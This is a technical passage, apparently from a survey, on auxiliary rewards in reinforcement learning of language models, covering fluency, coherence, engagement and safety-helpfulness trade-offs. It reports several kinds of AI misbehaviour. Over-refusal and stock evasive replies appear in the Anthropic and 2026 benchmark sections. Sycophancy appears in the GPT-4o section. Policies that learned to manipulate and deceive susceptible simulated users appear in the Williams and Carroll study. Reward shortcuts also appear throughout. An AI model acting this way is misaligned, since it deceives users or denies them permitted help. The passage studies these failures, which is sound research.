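They chose these fixed weights by hand, whereas some newer methods adjust a fluency weight during training. Style has twice the weight of content, but the style reward runs only from −0.5 to 0.5 and the content reward from −1 to 1, so both span two points after weighting. Fluency spans half a point. The content reward depends on whether a word, and four short phrases containing it, also occur at that place in the source. Losing one of these five matches lowers the content reward by 0.4, so a replacement word's probability has to be 0.8 higher to make up for it. In practice, the fluency term can do little more than decide between words with nearly equal style and content rewards.

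It also barely distinguishes an unusual word from an absurd one. A word with a probability of 1 in 100 gets a reward less than 0.005 higher than a word with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Human raters gave the trained model's rewritten reviews 4.46 out of 5 for fluency, up from 3.67 before reinforcement learning. A comparison model trained with similar rewards scored only 3.68. It used an older method that estimates each token's share of the reward by completing the sentence several times and scoring the results. Delivering the reward token by token therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, as sentence-level rewards did in the detoxification work of Wu and colleagues. None of the experiments removed the fluency reward, so its own contribution is unknown, but one result suggests that it was a weak safeguard. When training started from a model that copied its input, fluency fell from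 4.67 to 3.52 despite the fluency reward, while the style rating rose from 0.71 to 3.27. Some decline in fluency was to be expected, because people had written the copied sentences.

*Negative perplexity* scores the whole text at once, by taking its perplexity under $q$ and reversing the sign:

$$R_{\mathrm{flu}}(y) = -\mathrm{PPL}_q(y)$$

A single unlikely token has a large effect on this reward. Suppose $q$ gives each of a question's ten tokens a probability of 0.2. The perplexity is 5 and the reward is −5. If one token instead belongs to a rare name and has a probability of 0.0001, the reward drops to −10.7, although the question is just as well written. The average token probability falls only from 0.20 to 0.18.

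In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared each question's negative perplexity with a fixed baseline of −10, so training would make questions above the baseline more likely and questions below it less likely. They found that the reward could depend on which name a question contained. A question that pointlessly repeated the name "Dan Smith" got a high reward, while one that did the same with "Kenji Mizoguchi" got a low one. A question asking in what year a music company "was born" also scored well.

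They also trained with a relevance reward and an answerability reward, and had people rate questions on 200 passages.

| Reward used in training | Gain in fluency reward | Human fluency rating (1–5) | Unreadable questions | Readable questions rated answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.98 | 11.8% | 67% |
| Fluency | +1.48 | 4.07 | 10.7% | 61% |
| Relevance | +1.06 | 4.24 | 4.4% | 70% |
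| All three | +1.57 | 4.10 | 10.0% | 53% |

The fluency reward raised its own score by more than the relevance reward did, but human raters found the questions from the model trained for relevance more fluent. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how well each reward tracks human judgement. The relevance reward rose steadily with human ratings, while the fluency reward hardly did. Most of the rated questions came from models already trained on these rewards. They recommend checking a new reward's correlation with human ratings at the outset.

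A third kind of fluency reward uses a *masked language model*, which has learned to fill in blanks and so considers the words on both sides. Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim (2022), in *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to shorten sentences by deleting words. Their fluency reward was

$$R_{\mathrm{flu}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \ell(y_i \mid y)$$

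where $\ell$ is the masked model's raw score for a word, before conversion to a probability. Since a shortened sentence is a finished text, they argue, the scorer should use the whole of it, and a masked model did better than a left-to-right one on their development data. To save computation they did not hide the word being scored. The scorer can therefore see its own answer, which may make an odd word look more plausible than it is, though they report that the estimates remained good.

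They divided this score by a constant to bring it into the range of two other rewards, then averaged the three. One of the other rewards measured similarity to the source sentence, and the other peaked at a target length. With few samples per update, the policy still tended to take the shortcut of keeping only the opening words of each sentence, which can be fairly fluent, fairly similar to the source and the right length. Drawing up to 100 samples and learning only from the best one worked much better.

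Like perplexity as a measure, rewards built on likelihood can also favour repetition.

### Coherence

Text can be fluent sentence by sentence and still not hang together. Sun, Yang and Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective*, trained a classifier to tell whether two pieces of text came from the same paragraph of a Wikipedia article. It turns each piece into a vector, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and computes

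$$p_{\mathrm{coh}} = \sigma\big(e_1^{\top} W e_2 + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. The classifier was right 94% of the time, against 92% for a person who tried 50 pairs. The expression inside the brackets then served as a reward when GPT-2 continued a prompt.

Given a prompt about severe breathing problems, the original GPT-2 switched to seat belts and airbags. The trained model kept to medical vocabulary, but it also wrote that "Salt serves as a source of antibiotics". Sun and colleagues judged the results only by reading them, and found the trained model's text closer to the topic but sometimes less natural in wording and grammar. The classifier's training data probably explains the nonsense. Two sentences picked at random from Wikipedia are nearly always about different subjects, so a classifier can distinguish them from adjacent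 sentences by vocabulary alone, without learning whether one sentence follows from another.

Xie and colleagues based their relevance reward on a classifier trained with harder negative examples. Some paired a passage with a question about a different passage. Others took the right question and replaced a name in it, either with one that the passage never mentions or with another from the same passage. Swapping in a name from the same passage can produce a question that stays on topic but makes no sense, such as one in which a book writes William Shakespeare. The reward was $-\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the classifier's probability that the question is relevant, with a tiny constant inside the logarithm to keep it finite. They compared this reward with a baseline of $\log 2$, which a question exceeds when $P$ is above 0.5. The logarithm also increases the reward for the rare questions that are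 clearly relevant. The classifier still had trouble with questions about something the passage leaves out, such as a singer's year of birth when the passage only names her songs.

A second language model can also supply the coherence reward, without any classifier. *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes* (Su, Jhan and colleagues, 2021) trained a chatbot to influence what the other party says next, using frozen chatbots to play the user. The *intention reward* $R_I$ scored only the simulated user's answer, which might have to be long, express a chosen emotion or contain words from a list, such as foods. Trained on this reward alone, the chatbot ignored what the user had said and gave almost the same reply every time. Its *conditional perplexity*, which measures how surprising a reply is given the input, exceeded 10,000, compared with about 50 for the untrained chatbot. The overlap between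 its replies to different inputs rose from 0.62 to about 0.99, where 1 means identical.

The remedy was a second reward, the likelihood of the reply $y$ to the input $x$ under a separate GPT-2 model:

$$R = \lambda R_I + (1-\lambda)R_C, \qquad R_C = q(y \mid x)$$

Taken literally, the definition of $R_C$ gives tiny values. A ten-token reply in which each token has a probability of 0.2 has a likelihood of about one in ten million. The length reward counts whole words, so $\lambda$ can balance the two rewards only if one of them is rescaled.

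With both rewards, conditional perplexity on the length task came down to between 32 and 111, depending on the practice partner. People were less easily satisfied. Nineteen participants rated how relevant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Intention | Untrained | Practised on GPT-2 | On a movie-dialogue bot | On a retrieval bot | On all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 3.10 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 1.52 | 2.79 |
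| Anxious answers | 3.10 | 3.89 | 4.21 | 3.68 | 3.21 |
| Food words | 3.10 | 2.63 | 2.42 | 1.47 | 1.53 |

For the food intention, the chatbot usually ended up asking "What is your favorite food?" whatever the user had said. A second model is unlikely to score this question low, since it is plausible after almost any remark. The likelihood reward prevented gibberish but not changes of subject. Relevance improved only for anxiety, perhaps because the conversations were already about feelings, so a fitting reply was often also an effective one.

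### Engagingness

No formula measures whether people enjoy a text, so developers learn this from human judgments. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues collected more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations in which professional screenwriters had picked the better one. Their reward model first writes an analysis of coherence, originality, emotional engagement and fit with the outline, then picks the better continuation. On 500 new pairs, it agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time. An ordinary reward model of the same size, which outputs only a number, agreed 54.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

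One way to train a story writer with GRPO is to pick one story from each group at random as a reference. Every other story gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. This signal is coarse. If the reference is the best story in the group, all the others get −1 and any ranking among them is lost.

Human judges preferred the resulting stories to those of an otherwise identical system with the ordinary reward model in 62.7% of comparisons. Using the more accurate reward model thus led to better stories, even though its judgments still differed from the experts' on nearly one pair in three. The ablations replace one reward model with another and never remove the engagement criterion, so they provide evidence about how to build an engagement reward but don't test whether adding one to a different primary reward would help.

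User behaviour is a cheaper signal, and a developer can count thumbs-up clicks, how long people write or how often they return on a far larger scale than a panel of screenwriters could rate text. But people also click, write and return for reasons unrelated to quality. The length intention of Su and colleagues, which rewards a chatbot for getting the user to say more, is a small controlled test of such a signal. Training the chatbot with one simulated user, the movie-dialogue bot, raised that bot's answers from 3.7 to 10.1 words. Real people, however, gave the trained chatbot answers of 2.7 words, compared with 5.8 for the untrained version. When the chatbot was trained with all three bots at once, people's answers rose to 7.2 words. With 19 participants these figures are rough, but they suggest that a policy trained against one simulated user can learn that simulation's quirks and little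 about people.

The best-known failure of a user signal is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, made the model markedly *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI concluded that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

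An added term can do this without any change to the primary reward. In an invented example, an honest answer has a primary reward of 0.8 and a user-feedback reward of 0.4, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight of the user feedback, the totals are $0.8 + 0.4w$ and $0.6 + 0.9w$. The flattering answer therefore has the higher total once $w$ exceeds 0.4, even though its primary reward is still lower.

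OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the update's other changes, which included newer data and a different use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone. Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The live comparison could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on user approval, as the new reward did.

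Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had studied the mechanism under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, they learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else, which would keep the average quality score high. Mixing in safety training, or having an LLM judge filter the training data, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, as the chatbot study suggests, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a deployed product.

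### Several quality rewards at once

If each reward covers one quality, the obvious plan is to use several. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tried this on a system that listens and answers in speech. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses instead of scoring new samples. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, it minimises

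$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

which raises the odds of the preferred response compared with what they were under the reference model.

The researchers built a separate set of response pairs for each quality. An LLM judge rated the wording for coherence and relevance, and a repetition measure disqualified high-scoring candidates that kept repeating themselves. Another model estimated how natural the audio sounded. Speech recognition tested intelligibility by comparing the recognized words with the intended ones. In the last set, the preferred response was the one whose emotional tone was closest to a human speaker's in the original conversation. Both responses in each naturalness, intelligibility and emotion pair had the same words, so these rewards could not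 teach the system to say something different.

The researchers pooled the sets without weights, so each reward's influence depended partly on its number of pairs: 51,100 for wording, 32,000 for audio quality, 61,000 for intelligibility and 21,600 for emotion.

| Training | Judge's rating of wording (higher is better) | Audio quality (higher is better) | Word error rate (lower is better) | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
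|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1 | 2.29 |
| Only the reward for that column | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Wording, audio and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0 | not reported |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 3.00 |

The second row combines results from four models, each trained on one set of pairs. Joint training on all four sets kept most of the gain in audio quality and made speech more intelligible than training on the intelligibility pairs alone did. However, the emotion rank was worse than with no training, even though the emotion pairs alone had improved it. Arora and colleagues suspect that the judge of wording favours safe, generic answers, which leave little to express emotion about, and they found such answers among the outputs.

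The third row lacks the three-reward model's emotion rank, which would show whether adding the emotion pairs helped. If that rank was even worse, the pairs helped but were too few, and if it was better, they did harm. The emotion score is also an average rank among five systems, so it gives their order but not the size of the differences. The improvement in wording may partly reflect preferences shared by the two judges, because the one that built the training pairs and the smaller one that evaluated the results are both Qwen2.5 models.

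### When fluency needs no reward of its own

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) found a case in which a model stayed fluent without a fluency reward, contrary to the assumption behind all the rewards above. They wanted an assistant that writes natural Norwegian, a language with few human-written examples of good answers. The usual substitute is machine-translated English examples, which leave traces of translation in the model's style.

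The starting model had 11 billion parameters and extensive training on Norwegian text, and it learned the question-and-answer format from 1,000 English examples. One version was then trained on machine-translated answers, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers, with a KL penalty. An LLM judge that wrote poor Norwegian itself scored the second version's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not for fluency.

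Five native speakers compared answers to 100 prompts. The version trained by reinforcement learning won 67.5% of the fluency comparisons against the translation-trained version, counting ties as half, and 91.8% against its own judge. The advantage over the translation-trained version is modest in practice, since the annotators rated about a third of those pairs equally fluent.

The researchers then repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with a scorer trained on corrected essays and back-translated sentences. The scorer agreed with the annotators' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. The judges' fluency scores ranged from 39% to 84%, yet every trained policy scored between 92% and 94%. There was almost no correlation (0.067) between a judge's fluency and its policy's. In a longer run, the policy's score rose from 87.5% to about 93% in the first 50 steps, as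 the model stopped answering in English, and then stayed level.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why this can work. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so a fluent model stays fluent as long as clumsy text doesn't get a higher reward. The Norwegian judge scored the whole answer, and there was no reason for it to score bad Norwegian higher. Su and colleagues computed their intention reward without using the chatbot's sentence, so gibberish that provoked a long answer could outscore every sensible reply, and they needed a second reward.

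The Norwegian comparison did not include a fluency reward, so it cannot show whether one would have helped. It does show that this kind of training can leave existing style problems in place. When Samuel and colleagues translated the 1,000 introductory examples into Norwegian, fluency after reinforcement learning was 91.0%, compared with 94.2% when they left the examples in English. The policy had picked up some translated style before reinforcement learning began, and the reward did not penalize that style. A fluency term is therefore most useful when the starting model already writes badly, or when bad text can score well on the primary reward.

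## What happens when harmlessness is the only target

Rewards for fluency and coherence do little to stop a model from refusing too often, because a refusal can be fluent, coherent and on topic. Researchers at Anthropic encountered this problem when they began training assistants to be harmless, and described it in three papers from 2022 and 2023. In the first two, the reward also covered helpfulness, but some policies were still too cautious. The third includes a training run whose reward left out helpfulness.

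### The same reply to every sensitive question

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of human preferences. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, and training treated the other reply as preferred. The score for PPO came from a reward model trained on both sets, because a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other.

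Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. As evidence, they compared the scores of a 52-billion-parameter policy with those of the replies in the preference data. The policy's scores reached the upper end of the data's range on provocative prompts but stayed well inside it on requests for help, which left room to improve.

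The training included a KL penalty with a $\beta$ of only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. On this reward model's scale, when two replies differ by 0.1 points, people should prefer the higher-scoring one only about 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

To address this, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which give the policy more practice on questions where a stock reply scores badly. They call this a partial solution, and some of the paper's sample replies still show traces of the habit.

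### Why refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on

Answering a harmful prompt with "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, so the policy only has to recognise which prompts are harmful. Helpfulness is harder to learn because every request needs a different answer.

A model could respond better to a harmful request by explaining what is wrong with it and trying to talk the user out of it, which Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation". Their data contained few examples of this, because workers had chosen the more harmful reply at each turn and the conversations got worse as they went on. Comparing two bad replies can teach a reward model what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply looks like. The researchers planned to collect new data in which workers would choose the best reply. In early versions of the experiment, workers sometimes got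 confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful reply.

An invented example shows how little a policy gains by moving beyond refusal. Suppose a harmlessness scorer gives every refusal 0.95. A reply that engages with a sensitive question gets 0.98 if the policy handles it well and 0.30 if it makes a mistake. If the policy handles a share $p$ of these questions well, engaging earns an average of

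$$0.98\,p + 0.30\,(1-p) = 0.30 + 0.68\,p$$

Engaging has a higher average reward than refusing, which scores 0.95, only if $p$, the share of questions the policy handles well, is above 95.6%. A policy that handles 90% of questions well averages 0.91, so training pushes it towards refusal. Even a policy that handled every question well would score only 0.03 more than one that always refused. If an auxiliary reward gave engaged replies 0.2 points more than refusals, engaging would have the higher average reward once the policy handled more than 66% of questions well.

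GRPO also makes it hard for a policy to stop refusing. Once the policy refuses a prompt in every sample, it has no differences in reward to learn from, even if an excellent reply would score higher.

### Harsh replies and stock reassurance

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would never be evasive. They traced the earlier evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. They replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model.

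The method starts with a supervised stage, in which a model trained only for helpfulness answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. A second model then learns from the rewritten answers, which were rarely evasive. In the reinforcement learning stage, this second model writes pairs of replies, and a language model judges which reply better fits a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

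The trained assistant was almost never evasive, but too much training made some replies overly harsh and added stock reassurance to others, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model correctly rejected the idea, but then told the user that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen if they wanted to talk. Like a refusal, such reassurance fits almost any provocative prompt and is unlikely to be harmful.

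The researchers tried several remedies and judged them by reading the results. They rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory replies, which seemed to help. Using all 16 principles instead of one made the reward model's scores more robust. *Soft* labels, which give the probability that one reply is better than the other, worked much better than *hard* labels, which only mark one reply as better.

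However, when the judging model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited them to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more. The reason is probably that a probability $p$ teaches the reward model to separate the two replies by

$$r(a) - r(b) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

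A label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 points, a label of 80% to 1.4, and a label of 60% to only 0.4. Smaller reward gaps change the policy's odds between replies less, so training pushes it less toward an extreme style. The limits applied only to the harmlessness labels, so they probably also gave helpfulness more influence on the reward.

The researchers also changed how they measured harmlessness. When two replies were equally harmless, they told crowdworkers to prefer the one that explained its objections over the one that avoided the question. By this standard, a model trained on the older human labels had a lower harmlessness rating late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Its reward model still rewarded evasion because the workers who labeled its training data had not been given this instruction.

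### Training with and without helpfulness data

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list of rules. They trained three 175-billion-parameter models for 500 steps, starting each from the same partly trained helpful assistant and using the same prompts. Half the prompts were ordinary requests for help, a quarter were attempts to provoke harmful replies, and a quarter were questions about traits such as a desire for power.

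Only the reward models differed. One was trained on 97,706 comparisons that a language model made using the good-for-humanity principle. Another was trained on the same comparisons plus an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness. The third, a baseline, was trained on helpfulness data and harmlessness labels made with the principles from *Constitutional AI*.

The paper tracks how the model trained without helpfulness data answered the question "What would be your choice between immortality and limitless power?"

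- At step 0, it chose immortality and gave reasons.
- At step 100, it still chose immortality, but added that limitless power could be dangerous and that the question had no right answer.
- At step 250, it said that it could not answer questions about preferences, and that such questions were best left to humans.
- At step 400, it recommended consulting family, friends, doctors, lawyers and counsellors.
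- At step 500, it began "I am not designed to provide advice about complex ethical questions" and ended by offering mental health resources.

The last reply is grammatical and polite, and at about 90 words it is longer than the original answer, so measuring perplexity, repetition or length would not reveal the problem. Its offer of counselling resembles the stock advice from the 2022 experiments.

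Crowdworkers compared the models' replies, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. A separate model, trained on human ratings of harm, also scored replies to 64 provocative prompts.

| Reward model learned from | Helpfulness rating | Harmlessness rating | Separate harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-for-humanity data only | Fell steadily | Matched the standard model at step 250, then fell | Least harmful |
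| Good-for-humanity and helpfulness data | Rose to match the standard model | Rose nearly to the level of the standard model | In between |
| Standard harmlessness and helpfulness data | Standard for comparison | Standard for comparison | Most harmful |

The model trained without helpfulness data got the best harm score even as its harmlessness rating from crowdworkers fell. The crowdworkers were told to penalise evasiveness when both replies were harmless, while the separate scorer could rate an evasive reply as very safe. The harm score alone would have made the most evasive model look best.

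Adding helpfulness data did not seem to weaken the intended behaviour much. Both good-for-humanity models consistently denied any interest in power or self-preservation, but the one trained with helpfulness data gave fuller answers. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it answered that it would not use deceptive or harmful means and would work with people to weigh the risks. The other model replied that it was not designed to give advice on complex ethical questions.

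This is close to a controlled test of including helpfulness in the reward, because both runs used the same starting model, prompts and number of steps. Requests for help made up half of the prompts in both runs, so the result also shows that such prompts are not enough by themselves. A larger share of them probably worked in 2022 because the reward model used then had learned to recognise a helpful answer.

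The comparison still leaves some explanations open. The reward model with helpfulness data learned from twice as many comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of data. The researchers also converted its good-for-humanity labels from soft to hard, to match the human labels. This probably hurt that model, because hard labels had given worse results in *Constitutional AI*. More seriously, the other reward model had learned only from questions about an AI's character, so its scores for everyday requests may have been unreliable. Helpfulness comparisons could have corrected those scores as well as rewarded help. The experiment also put both kinds of data into one reward model, so it did not test a separately weighted auxiliary reward.

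### Over-refusal in recent models

Several benchmarks from 2026 show that models still decline harmless requests, though the rate varies widely. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models on 542 expert-written biology prompts. A model should refuse 398 of these and answer the other 144, some of which are harmless questions about risky subjects. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The models that most reliably refused the dangerous prompts, all of them Claude models, also refused more of the harmless prompts than the other models did.

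| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% |

Both models mistakenly refused harmless prompts most often in the subjects closest to the dangerous ones. Other strict Claude models refused 10.6% to 13.7% of the harmless prompts. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 rarely refused harmless prompts but also refused only 5.6% of the dangerous ones.

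A model can refuse more dangerous prompts without doing much worse on harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous prompts to 73.5%, while its results on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, the share of its refusals that came from the developer API rose from none to almost all, so the improvement seems to come from a filter around the model instead of from new training.

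The number of refusals is also a poor guide to how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on groups of three protein-design tasks that were nearly identical except for the biological risk of the target protein. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The study measured discrimination by subtracting each model's refusal rate on low-risk tasks from its rate on high-risk ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at recognising the high-risk tasks.

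This measure counts refusing a high-risk task as correct, which is debatable because those tasks were framed as legitimate research. Counting refusals also misses partial answers. Nine of the 18 most advanced models often helped with the high-risk tasks but left out important parts and added warnings.

These figures are weak evidence about the rewards that developers used. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals were general appeals to safety policy, and they attribute this to the system through which users reach the models. Changing the Claude models' general instructions moved their refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models tested. This also suggests a filter that operates separately from the model. Marshall and colleagues counted blocked requests as refusals too, so neither study can show how much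 of the over-refusal comes from training.

Over-refusal also affects AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether a model goes ahead with an action or holds back. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. But about half of the scenarios target over-refusal, so the over-refusal rate may be lower in everyday work.

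### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

The high score for refusing explains why a policy refuses harmful requests, but not why it also refuses harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the harmless refusals to the wording of the training prompts. A harmful prompt usually contains plenty of harmless language, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". When a model learns to refuse the whole prompt, it also learns to associate the harmless parts with refusal. The paper calls these parts *refusal triggers*.

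To test this, they used GPT-4o to remove only the harmful intent from training prompts. For example, a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They then produced versions that were less and less similar to the original, ending with a question about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

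Researchers used supervised examples to train a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions to refuse harmful prompts. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them and 96% of the least similar versions. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71% and 45%, respectively. Refusals were less common when prompts were less similar to the training data. In a separate test, the harmless questions that Llama 2 refused also had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did. This correlation does not prove that the similarity caused the refusals.

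The explanation suggests training the model to answer the triggers themselves as a remedy. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. In one experiment, they trained the same version of Llama 3 using reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward and a KL penalty.

| Harmless data used in training | Refused: general questions | Refused: harmless versions of risky requests | Refused: hard borderline questions | Answered: harmful requests |
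|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% | 17% | 85% |
| Alpaca | 7% | 67% | 98% | 0.3% |
| Refusal triggers | 4% | 18% | 57% | 10% |

With Alpaca, the model seemed almost unchanged on general questions but refused nearly every borderline one. A developer who tested only everyday requests would have missed the refusals. The 2022 remedy of adding helpfulness prompts may be limited for a similar reason, since a model learns little from ordinary requests about harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

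Supervised training with Alpaca did much wider damage. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with none after reinforcement learning with the same data. Supervised training with the trigger examples led it to refuse only 1% of the problems.

The trigger data did not remove the trade-off. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the model answered 10% of the harmful requests instead of 0.3%, and it still refused more than half of the borderline questions. Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces refusals below the original level, but in most of their tests refusals remained above it. They identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a model that avoided a question in other words would count as having answered it. The true refusal rates may therefore be higher, and some of the harmful requests counted as answered may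 have received no useful help.

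## Rewarding helpfulness and safety in the same answer

Developers can add a helpfulness reward to safety training in two ways. With *prompt mixing*, they add harmless prompts to the training set and reward helpful answers to those, but reward answers to harmful prompts only for safety. With *joint scoring*, they score each answer for both safety and helpfulness, even when the prompt is harmful.

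Prompt mixing can keep refusals from spreading to harmless requests if the added prompts resemble those the model wrongly refuses. It cannot improve the answers to harmful prompts, because a curt refusal, a lecture and a change of subject are equally safe. Developers also have to sort the prompts in advance, which is difficult for *dual-use* requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a student or from someone planning an attack.

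Scoring helpfulness and safety together can distinguish between safe answers. If a policy refuses a harmful prompt in every sample, GRPO can learn nothing from a safety reward, but a helpfulness score would still favour refusals that explain the problem or suggest a safe alternative. However, if all the training prompts are dangerous, the best answers will mostly be polite refusals, and the model may learn to refuse harmless requests too. Joint scoring also needs a way to prevent a high helpfulness score from making up for a dangerous answer.

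### Graded rules on top of a helpfulness score

An early version of joint scoring came from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model that had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, and added points for following written rules:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Most of the $\phi_i$ are probabilities that a statement about the answer is true, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. An LLM judge, the *grader*, estimates these probabilities. One of the statements is that the answer is incoherent, meaning that it does not follow from the conversation, for example because it suddenly starts talking about pizza.

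The right behaviour depends on the prompt. Some prompts call for a full answer and others for a brief refusal, while messages about self-harm call for a gentler one. The rules rank the possible answers to each kind of prompt. A program then fits the weights $w_i$ by minimising, over pairs of answers,

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_{\mathrm{worse}}) - R(x,y_{\mathrm{better}})\big)$$

which is zero once the better answer's total is at least one point higher. If the helpfulness model gave a dangerous answer 2.0 and a good refusal 0.5, for instance, the rules would have to favour the refusal by 2.5 points. The helpfulness model did need correcting. On prompts that called for refusal, its scores did not separate perfect refusals from badly worded ones or from harmful answers.

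The researchers compared three policies about the size of GPT-4. One was trained on helpfulness alone, another with a reward model also trained on human safety ratings, and the third with the graded rules.

| Training | Safe answers (human raters) | Harmless prompts answered (human raters) | Safe answers (automatic) | Harmless prompts answered (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 94% | 98% | 87% | 98% |
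| Human safety ratings | 100% | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Graded rules | 97% | 97% | 94% | 95% |

The automatic evaluation used the grader's judgements, so it overlaps with the training reward, as Mu and colleagues acknowledge. The human raters did not know which model had written each answer, but they were researchers on the team, and only 70 of their prompts called for a firm refusal. Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, provided a more independent check because it had no role in the training. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chats, it rated 86% of the helpfulness-only model's answers safe, compared with 99% for the model trained on human ratings and 95% for the one trained on graded rules. The model trained on graded rules therefore gave slightly fewer safe answers than the one trained on human ratings, but it refused far less often.

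The first version of the model in the second row refused every harmless prompt in the test set, so it had to be fixed before it could serve as a baseline. The human ratings contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, so the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed the problem by including a refusal among the poor answers for every harmless prompt.

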